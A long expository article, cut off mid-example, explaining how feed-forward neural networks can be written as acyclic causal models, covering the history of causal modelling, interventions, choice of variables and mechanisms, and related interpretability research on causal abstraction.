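# Describing a feed-forward neural network as an acyclic causal model

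## What an acyclic causal model is, and why it is applied to neural networks

A causal model describes mathematically which quantities in a system depend on which others, and what happens when someone changes one of them from outside. It has a set of variables, each with a range of possible values. Each variable also has a mechanism, which is a function that sets its value from the values of its parents, the variables on which it directly depends. The model is acyclic if no chain of dependencies leads from a variable back to itself. Geneticists, economists, statisticians and philosophers developed these models for subjects such as heredity and national income. In the past decade, interpretability researchers have applied them to trained neural networks to study how the networks produce their outputs.

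### A model with three variables

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example, and three of the grill's seven variables are enough to show how a model works. Gas level runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and Flame has the same range. Meat runs from 0 (raw) through 1 (rare) and 2 (medium) to 3 (well done). Suppose that the cook has put the meat on the grill, pressed the igniter and turned the gas to high. The equations are then:

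- Gas level = 3
- Flame = Gas level
- Meat = Flame

The first equation is a constant because nothing inside the model determines the gas level. The graph has an arrow to each variable from every variable used to compute it, so here arrows run from Gas level to Flame and from Flame to Meat. Solving the equations in order gives a high flame and well-done meat.

These equations are ordinary algebra, and they become causal through the way we use them to represent interventions. Intervening on a variable means setting its value in a way that overrides its usual causes and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. For instance, the cook might pour kerosene into the grill and light it with a match. To represent a low flame produced this way, we replace Flame = Gas level with Flame = 1 and solve the equations again. The meat now comes out rare, and the gas level stays at 3 because its equation does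 not contain Flame. In the graph, the intervention removes the arrow into Flame but keeps the arrow out of it.

Algebra alone would not give this result, because rearranging an equation does not change what causes what. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, give the example of a device that adds two voltages, X3 = X1 + X2. The equation X2 = X3 − X1 is equally true of the device, but X3 and X1 do not cause X2. In a causal model, the variable on the left of the equals sign is therefore the one that the mechanism sets. The book also describes an "and" gate, in which current flows out only if it flows in through both lines, so that X3 = X1 · X2 with every variable either 0 or 1. The two devices have the same graph, with arrows from X1 and X2 into X3. A graph therefore shows which variables depend on which, but only the mechanisms specify how.

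Whether one variable is a direct cause of another depends on which variables the model includes. If the modeller leaves out Flame, the arrow runs straight from Gas level to Meat, and that model is also correct. The equations hold only while the background conditions left out of the model stay fixed. For example, Flame = Gas level is false if there is no oxygen or the igniter isn't pressed.

### Where causal models come from

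The earliest forerunner of these graphs is path analysis, which the geneticist Sewall Wright invented in 1918. *Wright's path analysis* (Dong, 2024) reconstructs how he used it in 1920 to study how much heredity and environment each contribute to the coat patterns of guinea pigs. A correlation between two animals combines every possible cause of their resemblance. To separate these causes, Wright drew a diagram with arrows into the coat pattern from heredity, environment and irregularities of development, and gave the arrows the coefficients h, e and d. He then used two principles to turn the diagram into equations. First, the squares of the coefficients on the arrows into a variable add up to one, so h² + e² + d² = 1. Second, the correlation between two variables is found by multiplying the coefficients along each causal path that connects them and adding up the products.

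Wright took the correlations from data and some of the coefficients from Mendel's laws, then solved equations for the other coefficients. In a randomly mating group, he attributed 42.2 per cent of the variation to heredity, 57.5 per cent to irregular development, and very little to the environment. The method assumed that effects were linear and additive and that the diagram had no loops, and it required Wright to know the arrows beforehand. Statisticians showed little interest. Karl Pearson, the dominant figure in the field, regarded causation as no more than perfect correlation. Dong argues that Pearson's hostility explains only part of the neglect, because the path diagram was also an unfamiliar formalism and nobody had yet demonstrated its power rigorously.

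In *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (2014), the computer scientist Judea Pearl traces the modern idea of an intervention to a 1943 paper by Haavelmo, a Norwegian economist. Haavelmo asked how to predict consumption if a government held national income at a given level. He kept the equations for consumption and private investment and changed only the one for income, adding a term for government spending that adjusts to keep income constant. In 1960, Strotz and Wold instead deleted the equation for the manipulated variable, which is the operation the cook performed on the grill. Haavelmo's variables influenced one another in both directions, so changing equations to represent an intervention does not require an acyclic model.

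Causal models took their present form around 1990, largely through the work of two groups. One group, Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines in the philosophy department at Carnegie Mellon University, combined graphs with probability. In their 1993 book, they examined when one can infer causes, and predict the effects of actions, from non-experimental samples. Their answer depends on assumptions about how a graph relates to the statistics it should produce, chiefly the Markov and faithfulness conditions. Under these assumptions, patterns of statistical independence are evidence about where the graph's arrows are, and an algorithm can use them to search for the graph.

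*Automated Search for Causal Relations*, by Spirtes, Glymour and colleagues, describes an example of such a search. A biologist had measured fourteen properties of soil and water at nine sites in a North Carolina estuary to learn which of them most influence the growth of a marsh grass. Different regression methods gave inconsistent answers. The group's PC algorithm first links every pair of variables, then deletes a link whenever the two variables turn out to be independent, either outright or once other variables are held constant. It left only acidity linked to growth. A greenhouse experiment partly supported this result. Salinity had little effect on the grass in very acidic or alkaline conditions, but it did matter at an intermediate acidity.

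In the 1980s, Pearl showed how graphs encode conditional independence, but according to Spirtes and colleagues he at first rejected a causal reading of those graphs because unobserved common causes seemed to make reliable search impossible. He later became the best-known advocate of that reading. His do-operator distinguishes observing a value from setting it. E(Y | X = x) is the average of Y in the cases where X happens to equal x, whereas E(Y | do(X = x)) is the average of Y when someone sets X to x. Seeing a low flame on the grill is a reason to think that the gas is low, but making the flame low with kerosene is not.

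The same replacement of an equation yields a definition of a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened. Write M for the model, u for the values that factors outside the model take in a particular case, and M_x for the model after the equation for X has given way to X = x. The value that Y would have had in that case, had X been x, is the solution for Y in M_x with u unchanged:

Y_x(u) = Y_{M_x}(u)

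"Had the flame been low, the meat would have been rare" is true of the grill because that is what the altered equations yield.

The two schools share most of their methods. Both use acyclic graphs, link them to conditional independence in the same way, and represent an intervention by removing the arrows into a variable. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines usually begin with data and look for the graphs that could have produced them. Pearl more often begins with assumptions an investigator is prepared to defend, and works out which questions those assumptions and data can answer together, so every conclusion has the form "if A, then C". The difference is one of emphasis, since each school has also worked on the other's problems. The subject also extends beyond these two schools. In a review in *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2026) count three major frameworks: structural equations,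 acyclic graphs and potential outcomes.

### What a feed-forward network computes

A neural network is a long calculation made of small, similar steps. Its basic element is the unit, or neuron, which holds a single number. To compute that number, the network multiplies each of the unit's incoming numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple fixed function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network does its task well. After training they stay fixed, and only the numbers in the units change from one input to the next.

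The units of a feed-forward network are arranged in layers, and the numbers in each layer depend only on earlier layers. A forward pass is one run of the calculation from the inputs to the outputs. If the network chooses among several answers, the last layer usually holds one number for each answer, called its logit. A final step converts the logits into probabilities, and the answer with the highest logit receives the highest probability.

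A network with two ReLU units is enough to compute the distance between two numbers a and b:

- H1 = ReLU(a − b)
- H2 = ReLU(b − a)
- Output = H1 + H2

The weights into H1 are 1 and −1, the weights into H2 are −1 and 1, both weights into the output are 1, and every bias is zero. For a = 5 and b = 3, the forward pass gives H1 = 2, H2 = 0 and an output of 2. With the inputs swapped, H1 is 0, H2 is 2, and the output is again 2.

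These lines already have the same form as the equations for the grill. Each has one variable on the left and the variables that determine it on the right, and no variable depends on itself, either directly or through other variables. Intervening is just as easy. If a programmer overwrites H1 with 7 during the first forward pass, the output becomes 7, while a, b and H2 do not change.

### Why researchers describe networks this way

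The hard part for Wright, Haavelmo and the Carnegie Mellon group was finding out what the mechanisms were. Nobody can inspect the equations of an economy or hold a nation's income fixed to check them. With a neural network, however, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts in an obvious sense, as *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) observes, since the weights and the functions applied in each unit account for everything the network does. The paper adds that, unlike with weather, brains and economies, researchers can measure and change a network's smallest variables with perfect precision, so they can test any claim about its structure very strictly by experiment. Its definition of a causal model leaves out probability because the networks it considers are deterministic.

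Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, draw the same contrast with the human brain. They also point out that "mechanistic interpretability", the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside networks, takes its name from the causal mechanisms of causal models. In its narrow technical sense, the term covers only research that finds causal mechanisms leading from input to output through the network's internal values. Many authors now use it for any inspection of a network's internals, with little or no reference to causality.

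Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) state the correspondence formally in *Neural Network Attributions*. Their first proposition is that every layered feed-forward network has a corresponding structural causal model, the usual name for a causal model in Pearl's style. The model's variables are the network's neurons, layer by layer, along with a set of outside random variables that cause the inputs. Its mechanisms include the functions that compute each neuron. They prove the proposition in a few lines. Each neuron after the input layer is a function of the neurons in the layer before, and they assume that each input is a function of its own independent noise variable. A set of variables with such functions is, by definition, a structural causal model.

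The first step of the proof is a fact about the network, while the second is an assumption about where its inputs come from. This assumption is fairly strong for data such as images, where neighbouring pixels tend to vary together. Elsewhere, the paper allows for a hidden common cause behind several inputs. The network's own mechanisms do not depend on which assumption is made about the inputs.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues wrote that network architectures can be "trivially" interpreted as structural causal models, and they credited Kocaoglu and others with having shown this earlier. They wanted a better way to measure how much each input contributes to an output, and argued that existing methods let the other inputs distort the result. For the function y = ab, with a starting point of a = b = 2, the contribution of a is about 3.5 under one leading method when a = 3 and b = 5, but about 51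 when a = 3 and b = 100. This may not be a fault, since the effect of a on the product depends on b. Their own measure takes the average output when an intervention sets one input to a given value and the others are left to vary, and compares it with a baseline.

This purpose does not require the hidden neurons, and a corollary to the proposition removes them by substituting each function into the next until every output is a function of the inputs alone. The result is also a correct causal model. A network therefore has at least two correct causal models, one with a variable for every neuron and one with no internal variables. When the network is large, the first is too detailed for anyone to understand. The second does not show how the network gets from input to output, which is what interpretability researchers want to know.

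Anyone can write a feed-forward network as an acyclic causal model, so the question is when such a model describes the network's computation well. People could disagree about this even for the distance network. A natural summary of that network is "take the difference D = a − b, then drop the sign", which is itself a small causal model with D as its one intermediate variable. No unit in the network holds D, but D equals H1 − H2, and the summary gives the right output on every forward pass. Suppose a programmer now overwrites H2 with 2 while H1 is also 2, a combination that no input produces. D is then 0, so the summary predicts an output of 0, but the network returns 4. Whether this counts against the summary depends on which interventions a description has to get right, and on whether D was the right variable to choose.

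## Choosing the input, intermediate and output variables

Describing a network as a causal model starts with choosing the model's variables. For the distance network, one could choose the two units H1 and H2, or the difference D, which is not the value of any single unit, and these choices led to different predictions about one intervention. Geiger and colleagues call the result of this choice a signature. A signature specifies the set of variables and, for each variable, a range, which is the non-empty set of values it may take, but it does not include the mechanisms.

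A setting assigns values to variables. A partial setting covers some of the variables, and a total setting covers all of them. In the grill model, "Flame = 1" is a partial setting, and "Gas level = 3, Flame = 1, Meat = 1" is a total one. Any combination of one value from each variable's range is a total setting, even if the mechanisms would never produce it. The set of all these combinations is called the product of the ranges. The grill's three variables have four values each, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 total settings, but only one satisfies all three equations.

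Geiger and colleagues then sort the variables of an acyclic model into three kinds. Input variables depend on no other variable, output variables have no other variable that depends on them, and the rest are intermediate variables. Here, a variable depends on another exactly when the other is its parent. The mechanisms therefore determine a variable's kind, whatever the modeller calls it.

### The max network

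One of the examples that Geiger and colleagues use is a network that returns the larger of two positive numbers. It has two inputs, three ReLU units and one output:

- Y1 = ReLU(X1 − X2)
- Y2 = ReLU(X2 − X1)
- Y3 = ReLU(X1 + X2)
- Z = ½(Y1 + Y2 + Y3)

The first two units are the ones in the distance network, so Y1 + Y2 is the distance between the inputs, and Y3 is the sum of the inputs. Z computes the larger input by adding half the distance between the inputs to their midpoint. For the inputs 5 and 3, the units are Y1 = 2, Y2 = 0 and Y3 = 8, and the output is 5.

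| Variable | Kind | Range | Values that some input produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2 | input | positive real numbers | all of them |
| Y1, Y2 | intermediate | all real numbers | zero or above, but never both above zero |
| Y3 | intermediate | all real numbers | above zero |
| Z | output | all real numbers | above zero |

The description must include the range of the inputs, because weights that compute the maximum on one range may not compute it on a wider one. If the inputs were −1 and −3, Y3 would be 0, because ReLU turns their sum of −4 into 0. Y1 would be 2 and the output would be 1, although the larger input is −1.

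### Inputs, exogenous variables and default values

Pearl divides the variables of a causal model into endogenous variables, which the model's mechanisms determine, and exogenous variables, which factors outside the model determine. Whether a variable is endogenous or exogenous depends on what the model includes. Economists treat the interest rate as exogenous in a model of the market for goods alone, but it becomes endogenous when they add the market for money. Similarly, the values in a network's fifth layer are intermediate variables in a model of the whole network but input variables in a model of only the later layers.

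Input variables resemble exogenous variables, and Geiger and colleagues note that some authors call them that. But in Pearl's models, exogenous variables are usually unobserved disturbances with a probability distribution, and interventions act on the endogenous variables, whereas a network's inputs are numbers that the experimenter knows and chooses. Chattopadhyay and colleagues reconciled the two ideas by making the input neurons endogenous, each caused by an exogenous noise variable. Asiaee (2026) instead makes the input itself exogenous in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a statistical method for testing explanations of networks. Asiaee draws the input at random from a chosen distribution, and everything after it is deterministic.

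These conventions also differ in whether the input has a mechanism. In Asiaee's model, it has none. Geiger and colleagues require a mechanism for every variable, and the mechanism of a variable without parents can only return a constant, so each input variable has a default value. In the max network, both defaults are 1. Without an intervention, the solution is Y1 = 0, Y2 = 0, Y3 = 2 and Z = 1. Running the network on 5 and 3 means replacing the two constants with 5 and 3. Giving the network an input is then the same operation as overwriting a hidden unit, and the model has a solution before it receives an input.

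The default values have no significance. In another of the paper's examples, a network compares shapes, each represented by a pair of numbers, such as (0.682, 0.333) for a triangle. The default for every input unit is 0, and the pair (0, 0) does not represent any shape. Geiger and colleagues therefore suggest that anyone measuring how well a smaller model fits a network could count only interventions that set every input.

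Other authors leave out the defaults. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, assign the input values directly as the first step of the calculation. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, keep the definitions of Geiger and colleagues but define a model's solution relative to a given input. All these versions give the same values for any particular input.

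The definitions of an output also differ, and this difference can matter more. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a single input variable and calls all the others hidden, including the one that holds the final result. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), the modeller specifies which variables are outputs and may think of them as the ones somebody observes.

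| Work | Inputs | Variables in between | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues | input variables, each with a default constant | intermediate variables | variables on which no other depends |
| Sutter and colleagues | input nodes, set directly | inner nodes | nodes that represent the parts of the answer |
| Asiaee | one exogenous variable | endogenous variables | also endogenous |
| *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* | one input variable | hidden variables | also hidden |
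| *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* | a specified set of input variables | the remaining variables | variables that the modeller specifies |

Suppose the max network had a fourth unit, Y4 = ReLU(X1 − 2·X2), whose weight into Z was zero. Under the definition of Geiger and colleagues, Y4 would be an output variable because nothing depends on it, even though it is in the hidden layer and does not affect the answer. If the modeller specified the outputs instead, Y4 would be an output only if the modeller chose it. Letting the modeller specify the outputs is safer for trained networks, because they may contain useless units and researchers already know which numbers they regard as the answer.

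### How much of the network one variable should cover

A variable can be a single number or a list of numbers (a vector), so the modeller also has to choose how finely to divide the network into variables. In the max network, one could keep three variables for the hidden units or treat (Y1, Y2, Y3) as a single vector-valued variable. Large language models offer more choices. Most are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keep a vector for each token's position. Each layer adds its results to these vectors, and the running totals are called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads carry information between positions, and then a block of ordinary units, the MLP, processes each position separately. A variable might be a unit, a head's output, the vector at one position, or a whole layer.

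Single units are suitable variables when the question is about particular units. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, asks which units one can replace with a constant, or with a simple function of other units, without changing what the network does. The answer identifies particular units, so each unit has to be a variable. Asiaee adds that this model only gives interventions on the calculation a definite meaning, and is not a claim about causes in the outside world. Using single units has the disadvantage of requiring many variables. A unit may also have no clear meaning of its own if the network spreads a feature over many units.

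Treating each layer as one variable gives a much smaller model. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee describes a network with two hidden layers as a chain from X to H1 to H2 to Y. Every network with two hidden layers has this same graph, so the graph doesn't show what the units in a layer do. The choice of variables also affects whether an intervention counts as hard. Asiaee describes setting one neuron to zero as a hard intervention on a coordinate of H2, but Geiger and colleagues define a hard intervention as one that fixes an entire variable. If H2 is a single variable, zeroing one neuron isn't hard by their definition, because it gives H2 a new mechanism that still computes its other coordinates from H1.

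An attention head is a natural unit of analysis because it has its own weights and its own output, which an experimenter can overwrite. The vector at one position helps show where in a text, and at which layer, a network does something. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used units of two different sizes in turn to study how the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". They began with the vector at the last token position. Just before the MLP in layer 18, when they replaced the starting month or the number of months in that vector with the one from another question, the answer changed as predicted more than 95 per cent of the time. After that MLP, the success rate for replacing the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, which suggested that the model had already combined the two numbers.

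The vectors showed where the addition happened, but the researchers had to look at single units to learn how. They found 28 units, about 0.2 per cent of those in the MLP, that the model uses for adding months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. The units form clusters, and each cluster computes the sum in a pattern that repeats with its own period, such as 2, 5 or 10.

A wrong causal model can fit if one of its variables is assigned too large a part of the network. Pîslar and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 small to add three numbers. They looked for intermediate results in the whole residual stream after each layer, which has six positions with 768 dimensions each. Up to layer 4, they could replace any of the three numbers separately, which indicates that the network had not yet added them. Yet a causal model whose only intermediate variable was the complete sum also fitted perfectly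 at every layer. The part of the stream assigned to this variable had 256 dimensions, enough to hold all three numbers, and replacing all three also replaces their sum. The perfect fit is therefore not evidence that the early layers compute the sum.

At one extreme, a single variable can cover the entire calculation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues derived such a model, with no internal variables, which is correct but uninformative. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* calls this the trivial causal model. For the max network, it is Z = max(X1, X2). At the other extreme, the modeller can keep adding variables that have no effect on the output, such as Y4, without making the model wrong. Since models with very different levels of detail can all be correct, the modeller has to choose the level that suits the question at hand.

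### Logits, probabilities or the top answer

For a network that chooses among several answers, the output variable could hold the logits, the probabilities or only the top answer. The top answer is the easiest to compare with an algorithm, because an algorithm normally returns one answer. Sutter and colleagues use it for this comparison, defining it as the answer to which the network assigns the highest probability. However, this discards information about how close the decision was. Lowering the top answer's probability from 90 to 55 per cent has no effect on this variable, but a tiny change can alter it when two answers are almost equally probable.

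Asiaee gives a condition under which this cannot happen. If no logit changes by more than ε, and the top logit leads the next one by more than 2ε, the top answer stays the same. When Asiaee removed units from image classifiers, the method that selected them by their effect on the logits consistently improved how well the probabilities matched the original network's under intervention, but only slightly improved how often the top answers matched. A researcher who recorded only top answers would have seen little difference between the methods.

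Training also requires the finer variable. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to respond to interventions in the same way as a chosen causal model. They scored the results by whether the final answers agreed, but used the logits for training. A small adjustment to a weight usually leaves the top answer unchanged, so it gives almost no guidance on how to adjust the weights.

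Output probabilities have to form one variable whose value is the whole distribution, because they always add up to one. With two possible answers, for example, fixing one probability at 0.9 forces the other to be 0.1. Logits can vary freely, but they contain slightly more information than the behaviour requires, since adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

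### Weights as constants or variables

The max network's weights are constants inside the mechanisms, so they are not listed as variables. This is the usual choice for a trained network, whose weights no longer change. Geiger and colleagues (2022) made the same choice even though they were training their networks. Each training step produces a new causal model with the same variables and slightly different mechanisms.

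A modeller can make a weight a variable to study what would have happened if that weight had been different. The first mechanism of the max network would become Y1 = ReLU(W1·X1 + W2·X2), with W1 and W2 as additional input variables whose defaults are 1 and −1. Doing this for every weight would add nine input variables to the network's existing six variables. A model of training would need still more, because each weight would require a separate variable for every training step.

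Asiaee shows that an intervention fixing a unit at a value c is equivalent to deleting the unit and adding c times its outgoing weight to the bias of the next unit. For example, fixing Y3 at 8 in the max network turns the output's mechanism into Z = ½(Y1 + Y2) + 4. The resulting smaller network behaves like the original under the intervention.

### All real numbers, or only the values that occur

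Geiger and colleagues let Y1, Y2 and Y3 take any real value, although a ReLU never returns a negative number. An experimenter can therefore set Y1 to −4 while the inputs are 5 and 3, and the output becomes ½(−4 + 0 + 8) = 2. Allowing any real value is practical because nobody has to work out which values can occur, which would be very hard in a large network. But a network's response to values it never normally produces may reveal little about how it normally works.

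When Geiger and colleagues compare a network with a smaller model, they use a narrower set of values, giving an internal value a meaning in the smaller model only if some input to the network produces it. But if two units correspond to different variables of the smaller model, this still allows unusual combinations, such as the one in which both units of the distance network were 2, because each value on its own occurs on some input. Narrowing the range of each unit separately would not prevent this either.

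Such combinations can expose errors that no ordinary input would. Geiger and colleagues (2022) describe a network that returns "true" only if both of its inputs, A and B, are 1. Its hidden units are 0.45A + 0.05B and 0.05A + 0.5B, and it returns "true" if they add up to more than 1. The network is right on all four possible inputs, but it would be wrong to say that the first unit represents A and the second represents B. If they did, the network would return "true" when given the first unit's value from the input where only A is 1, which is 0.45, and the second unit's value from the input where only B is 1, which is 0.5. These add up to only 0.95, so it returns "false".

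The scale of a unit's values is also partly arbitrary. Multiplying Y1 by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves every output of the max network unchanged. Asiaee rescaled a network's units this way, by factors between 0.01 and 100, then pruned the network with a method that keeps the units whose values vary most. The sets of units kept in these equivalent networks overlapped by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.33 or so expected from random choice. Asiaee's own score, which also uses the outgoing weights, selected the same units every time. How much a unit varies is therefore a poor guide to its importance unless one also considers the mechanisms that use its value.

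### Variables that cannot be set independently

A signature assumes that each variable can take any value in its range, whatever values the others take. Overlapping variables violate this assumption. Suppose a modeller adds D = Y1 − Y2 to the max network alongside Y1 and Y2, and intends "set D to 5" to mean "change Y1 until it exceeds Y2 by 5". With the inputs 5 and 3, Y2 is 0. Setting Y1 to 1 and then D to 5 leaves Y1 at 5, but the opposite order leaves Y1 at 1. According to Geiger and colleagues, a basic property of hard interventions is that their order makes no difference when they act on different variables. The interventions on D and Y1 lack this property because the two variables overlap.

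A modeller could still add D as a separate readout with Y1 and Y2 as its parents. Setting D would have no effect on Y1, Y2 or Z, so D could not be a step in computing the answer. To make D a step, the modeller has to replace Y1 and Y2 with a new set of variables that includes D. A similar conflict arises if a model has one variable for a layer and another for a neuron in that layer. For this reason, Geiger and colleagues do not allow groups to overlap when they group a network's variables to match those of a smaller model.

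The assumption also fails if the inputs are restricted jointly. If a researcher tests the max network only on pairs in which the first number is larger, the values allowed for X2 depend on X1, so the permitted pairs do not form a Cartesian product. On these pairs, Y2 is always 0 and Z always equals X1. The description "the network copies its first input" is then correct on every test, although it is wrong for pairs in which the second number is larger.

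The LessWrong post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* bases an objection on this kind of restriction. In its example, a model copies its first input to an intermediate variable and from there to the output, while the second input has no effect on the output. The only permitted inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). A simpler model that treats the second input as the cause gives the right result on both, even when someone intervenes on the intermediate variable. On the input (1, 0), it would predict 0, but the original model outputs 1. The author concludes that a smaller model can pass the usual tests and still misrepresent how the larger one works.

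One commenter replied that explanations restricted to a narrow set of inputs are acceptable if they state the restriction, which here is that the two inputs are equal. The author answered that this condition guarantees correct predictions but does not make the explanation good. The author is right, but the example depends on excluding (1, 0). If each input has the range {0, 1}, the signature includes (1, 0), and running the model on it once shows which input matters. Researchers can usually run such an input on a real network, even if it never appeared in training. The post also suggests that readers who object to the restricted range can treat the two inputs as a single variable. That variable has a proper range of two values, but a model that uses it cannot show which of the two inputs affects the output.

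## Writing the mechanisms and finding the parents

The mechanisms complete a causal model by determining how each variable gets its value. Geiger and colleagues define the mechanism of a variable X as a function that takes a total setting and returns a value in the range of X:

F_X : Val_V → Val_X

Val_V is the set of all total settings, and Val_X is the range of X. The arguments therefore include every variable in the model, even X itself. The max network has six variables, so the mechanism of its first hidden unit is formally a function of six numbers, although only two of them matter:

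F_Y1(x1, x2, y1, y2, y3, z) = ReLU(x1 − x2)

This notation is wasteful, but it saves the modeller from deciding in advance what depends on what. Makhija (2026), in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, gives every mechanism the same arguments for this reason. The modeller can then work out the dependencies from the functions, drawing no arrow from one variable to another if the first makes no difference to the second's function. Other authors specify the parents first. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, the modeller puts the variables in order, and each variable's parents must come before it.

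Writing the mechanisms of a feed-forward network mostly means copying its weights and biases into a formula. Let h1, …, hn be the units of one layer, W_ij the weight from unit i to unit j of the next layer, and b_j the bias of unit j. The mechanism of unit j is then ReLU(h1·W_1j + … + hn·W_nj + b_j). In *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation*, Geiger, Potts and Icard (2023) write out the shape-comparing network from the previous section this way. The network has 8 inputs, 24 hidden units and 2 outputs. Four weight matrices and their biases define all the mechanisms after the inputs.

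### The test for a parent

Y is a parent of X if changing Y alone can change what X's mechanism returns. More exactly, there must be a setting z of all the variables other than Y, and two values y and y′ of Y, such that

F_X(z, y) ≠ F_X(z, y′)

Geiger and colleagues credit this test to the philosopher James Woodward, for whom causes are things that make a difference under intervention. One suitable setting is enough. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) say there is an arrow if a change to one variable can "in some context" bring about a change to the other. The setting does not have to be one that the whole model would produce, because the test concerns only the mechanism of X.

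The max network has nine arrows, and one comparison establishes each of them:

| Arrow | Held fixed | Change | Mechanism returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 → Y1 | X2 = 3 | X1 from 5 to 6 | 2, then 3 |
| X2 → Y1 | X1 = 5 | X2 from 3 to 4 | 2, then 1 |
| X1 → Y2 | X2 = 3 | X1 from 1 to 2 | 2, then 1 |
| X2 → Y2 | X1 = 5 | X2 from 6 to 7 | 1, then 2 |
| X1 → Y3 | X2 = 3 | X1 from 5 to 6 | 8, then 9 |
| X2 → Y3 | X1 = 5 | X2 from 3 to 4 | 8, then 9 |
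| Y1 → Z | Y2 = 0, Y3 = 8 | Y1 from 2 to 4 | 5, then 6 |
| Y2 → Z | Y1 = 0, Y3 = 8 | Y2 from 2 to 4 | 5, then 6 |
| Y3 → Z | Y1 = 2, Y2 = 0 | Y3 from 8 to 10 | 5, then 6 |

A single comparison that shows no difference does not rule out an arrow. If we had tested X1 → Y2 by raising X1 from 5 to 6 with X2 at 3, Y2 would have been 0 both times. We have to know what the mechanism returns on every setting, which for a network we can read from its formula. X1 is not a parent of Z because ½(y1 + y2 + y3) does not contain x1, but it is an ancestor of Z because it affects Z through the hidden units. There is also no arrow between Y1 and Y2, even though whenever one is positive the other is 0. They are related only because they have the same parents.

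For a ReLU unit, two checks replace the search through settings. An input with at least two possible values is a parent exactly when its weight is not zero and some setting within the ranges makes the unit's total positive. At such a setting, the unit's output equals the total. Changing the input changes the total, so the output becomes either a different positive number or zero.

Once we know the parents, we can leave out the other arguments and write F_Y1(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2), as most authors do. Makhija proves that the omitted arguments never affect the function's value. Suppose two total settings agree on all of X's parents. We can turn one into the other by changing the remaining variables one at a time. No step changes the value of F_X, because any variable whose change altered that value would be a parent of X.

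The proof uses settings that combine values from the two original ones, so it assumes that the variables can take their values independently. If the signature of the model in *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* included only the input pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), we could not change one input while holding the other fixed. The intermediate variable that copies the first input would then have no parents under the test, even though its value differs between (0, 0) and (1, 1).

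### Where the wiring and the parents differ

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) include the statement "The compute graph is the causal graph" in a section heading of *The Hydra Effect*, their study of a language model. A compute graph shows which values a program uses to calculate which others. They treat the input text as the exogenous variables, and the network's internal values and outputs as the endogenous ones. They add that this does not mean networks form causal models of their training data or learn to reason causally. Erik, a contributor to the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, likewise writes that acyclic deterministic causal models and static computational graphs are the same thing described in different terms.

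If a variable's parents are defined as the arguments of its function, the claim is true by definition. Under the difference-making test, only half of it is true. Every parent has an arrow in the compute graph, because a variable must enter the calculation to make a direct difference, but a variable can also enter the calculation without ever making a difference. Makhija therefore keeps two graphs. One is supplied with the model and shows which dependencies the model permits, and the other is extracted from the mechanisms and shows which dependencies exist. A model is exact if the two graphs are identical. Unused arrows never change the values a model computes, so they are harmless for running the network, but they mislead someone who wants to know which variables influence which others.

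The simplest unused arrow is a connection whose weight is zero. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units and one output, so the full wiring has 36 arrows. Twelve of the weights are zero, which leaves 24 arrows. Without the other 12, the graph shows that two units in the first hidden layer depend only on the first pair of inputs and the other two only on the second pair, which is how a person might divide up the task.

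That network was easy to interpret because its designers chose the weights by hand. Training seldom leaves a weight at exactly zero. The shape-comparing network, which performs the same task, has 208 weights. If none of them is zero and the hidden units can take any real value, the parent test returns all 208 arrows, and a weight of 0.0001 counts as much as a weight of 10. Geiger, Potts and Icard trained this network to follow a simple algorithm, and they remark that its weights give no insight into the fact that it does. Bleher (2026) makes a similar complaint about experiments in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, arguing that intervening on single neurons shows a link to everything downstream and so only reproduces the architecture. This is too strong for networks with zero weights but fair for most densely connected ones.

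An arrow can also be unused because of the range of inputs. The unit ReLU(−x − 1) has a weight of −1 on x, so the architecture has an arrow from x to the unit. But when x is zero or above, the total is at most −1 and the unit always returns 0, so x is not a parent on that range. Widening the range to include −3 makes x a parent without changing any weight, because the unit returns 2 there.

If we added such a unit to the max network, as Y5 = ReLU(−X1 − 1), it would have no parents because X1 is always positive. Y5 would then be an input variable by Geiger and colleagues' definition, even though it is in the hidden layer. The same question arises deeper in a network, where x may be the value of another ReLU unit. If a modeller lets x take any real value, so that the model covers an experimenter overwriting it with −3, the modeller has to include the arrow from x.

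### Information that the network does not use

Researchers often study a hidden unit by training a probe, a small separate model that predicts some quantity from the unit's value. A probe can succeed even when the network does not use that quantity. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a network that adds three numbers.

The input is x = (i, j, k), where each number is between 0 and 9. Three columns of weights produce three hidden values:

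- W1 = (1, 1, 0), so xW1 = i + j
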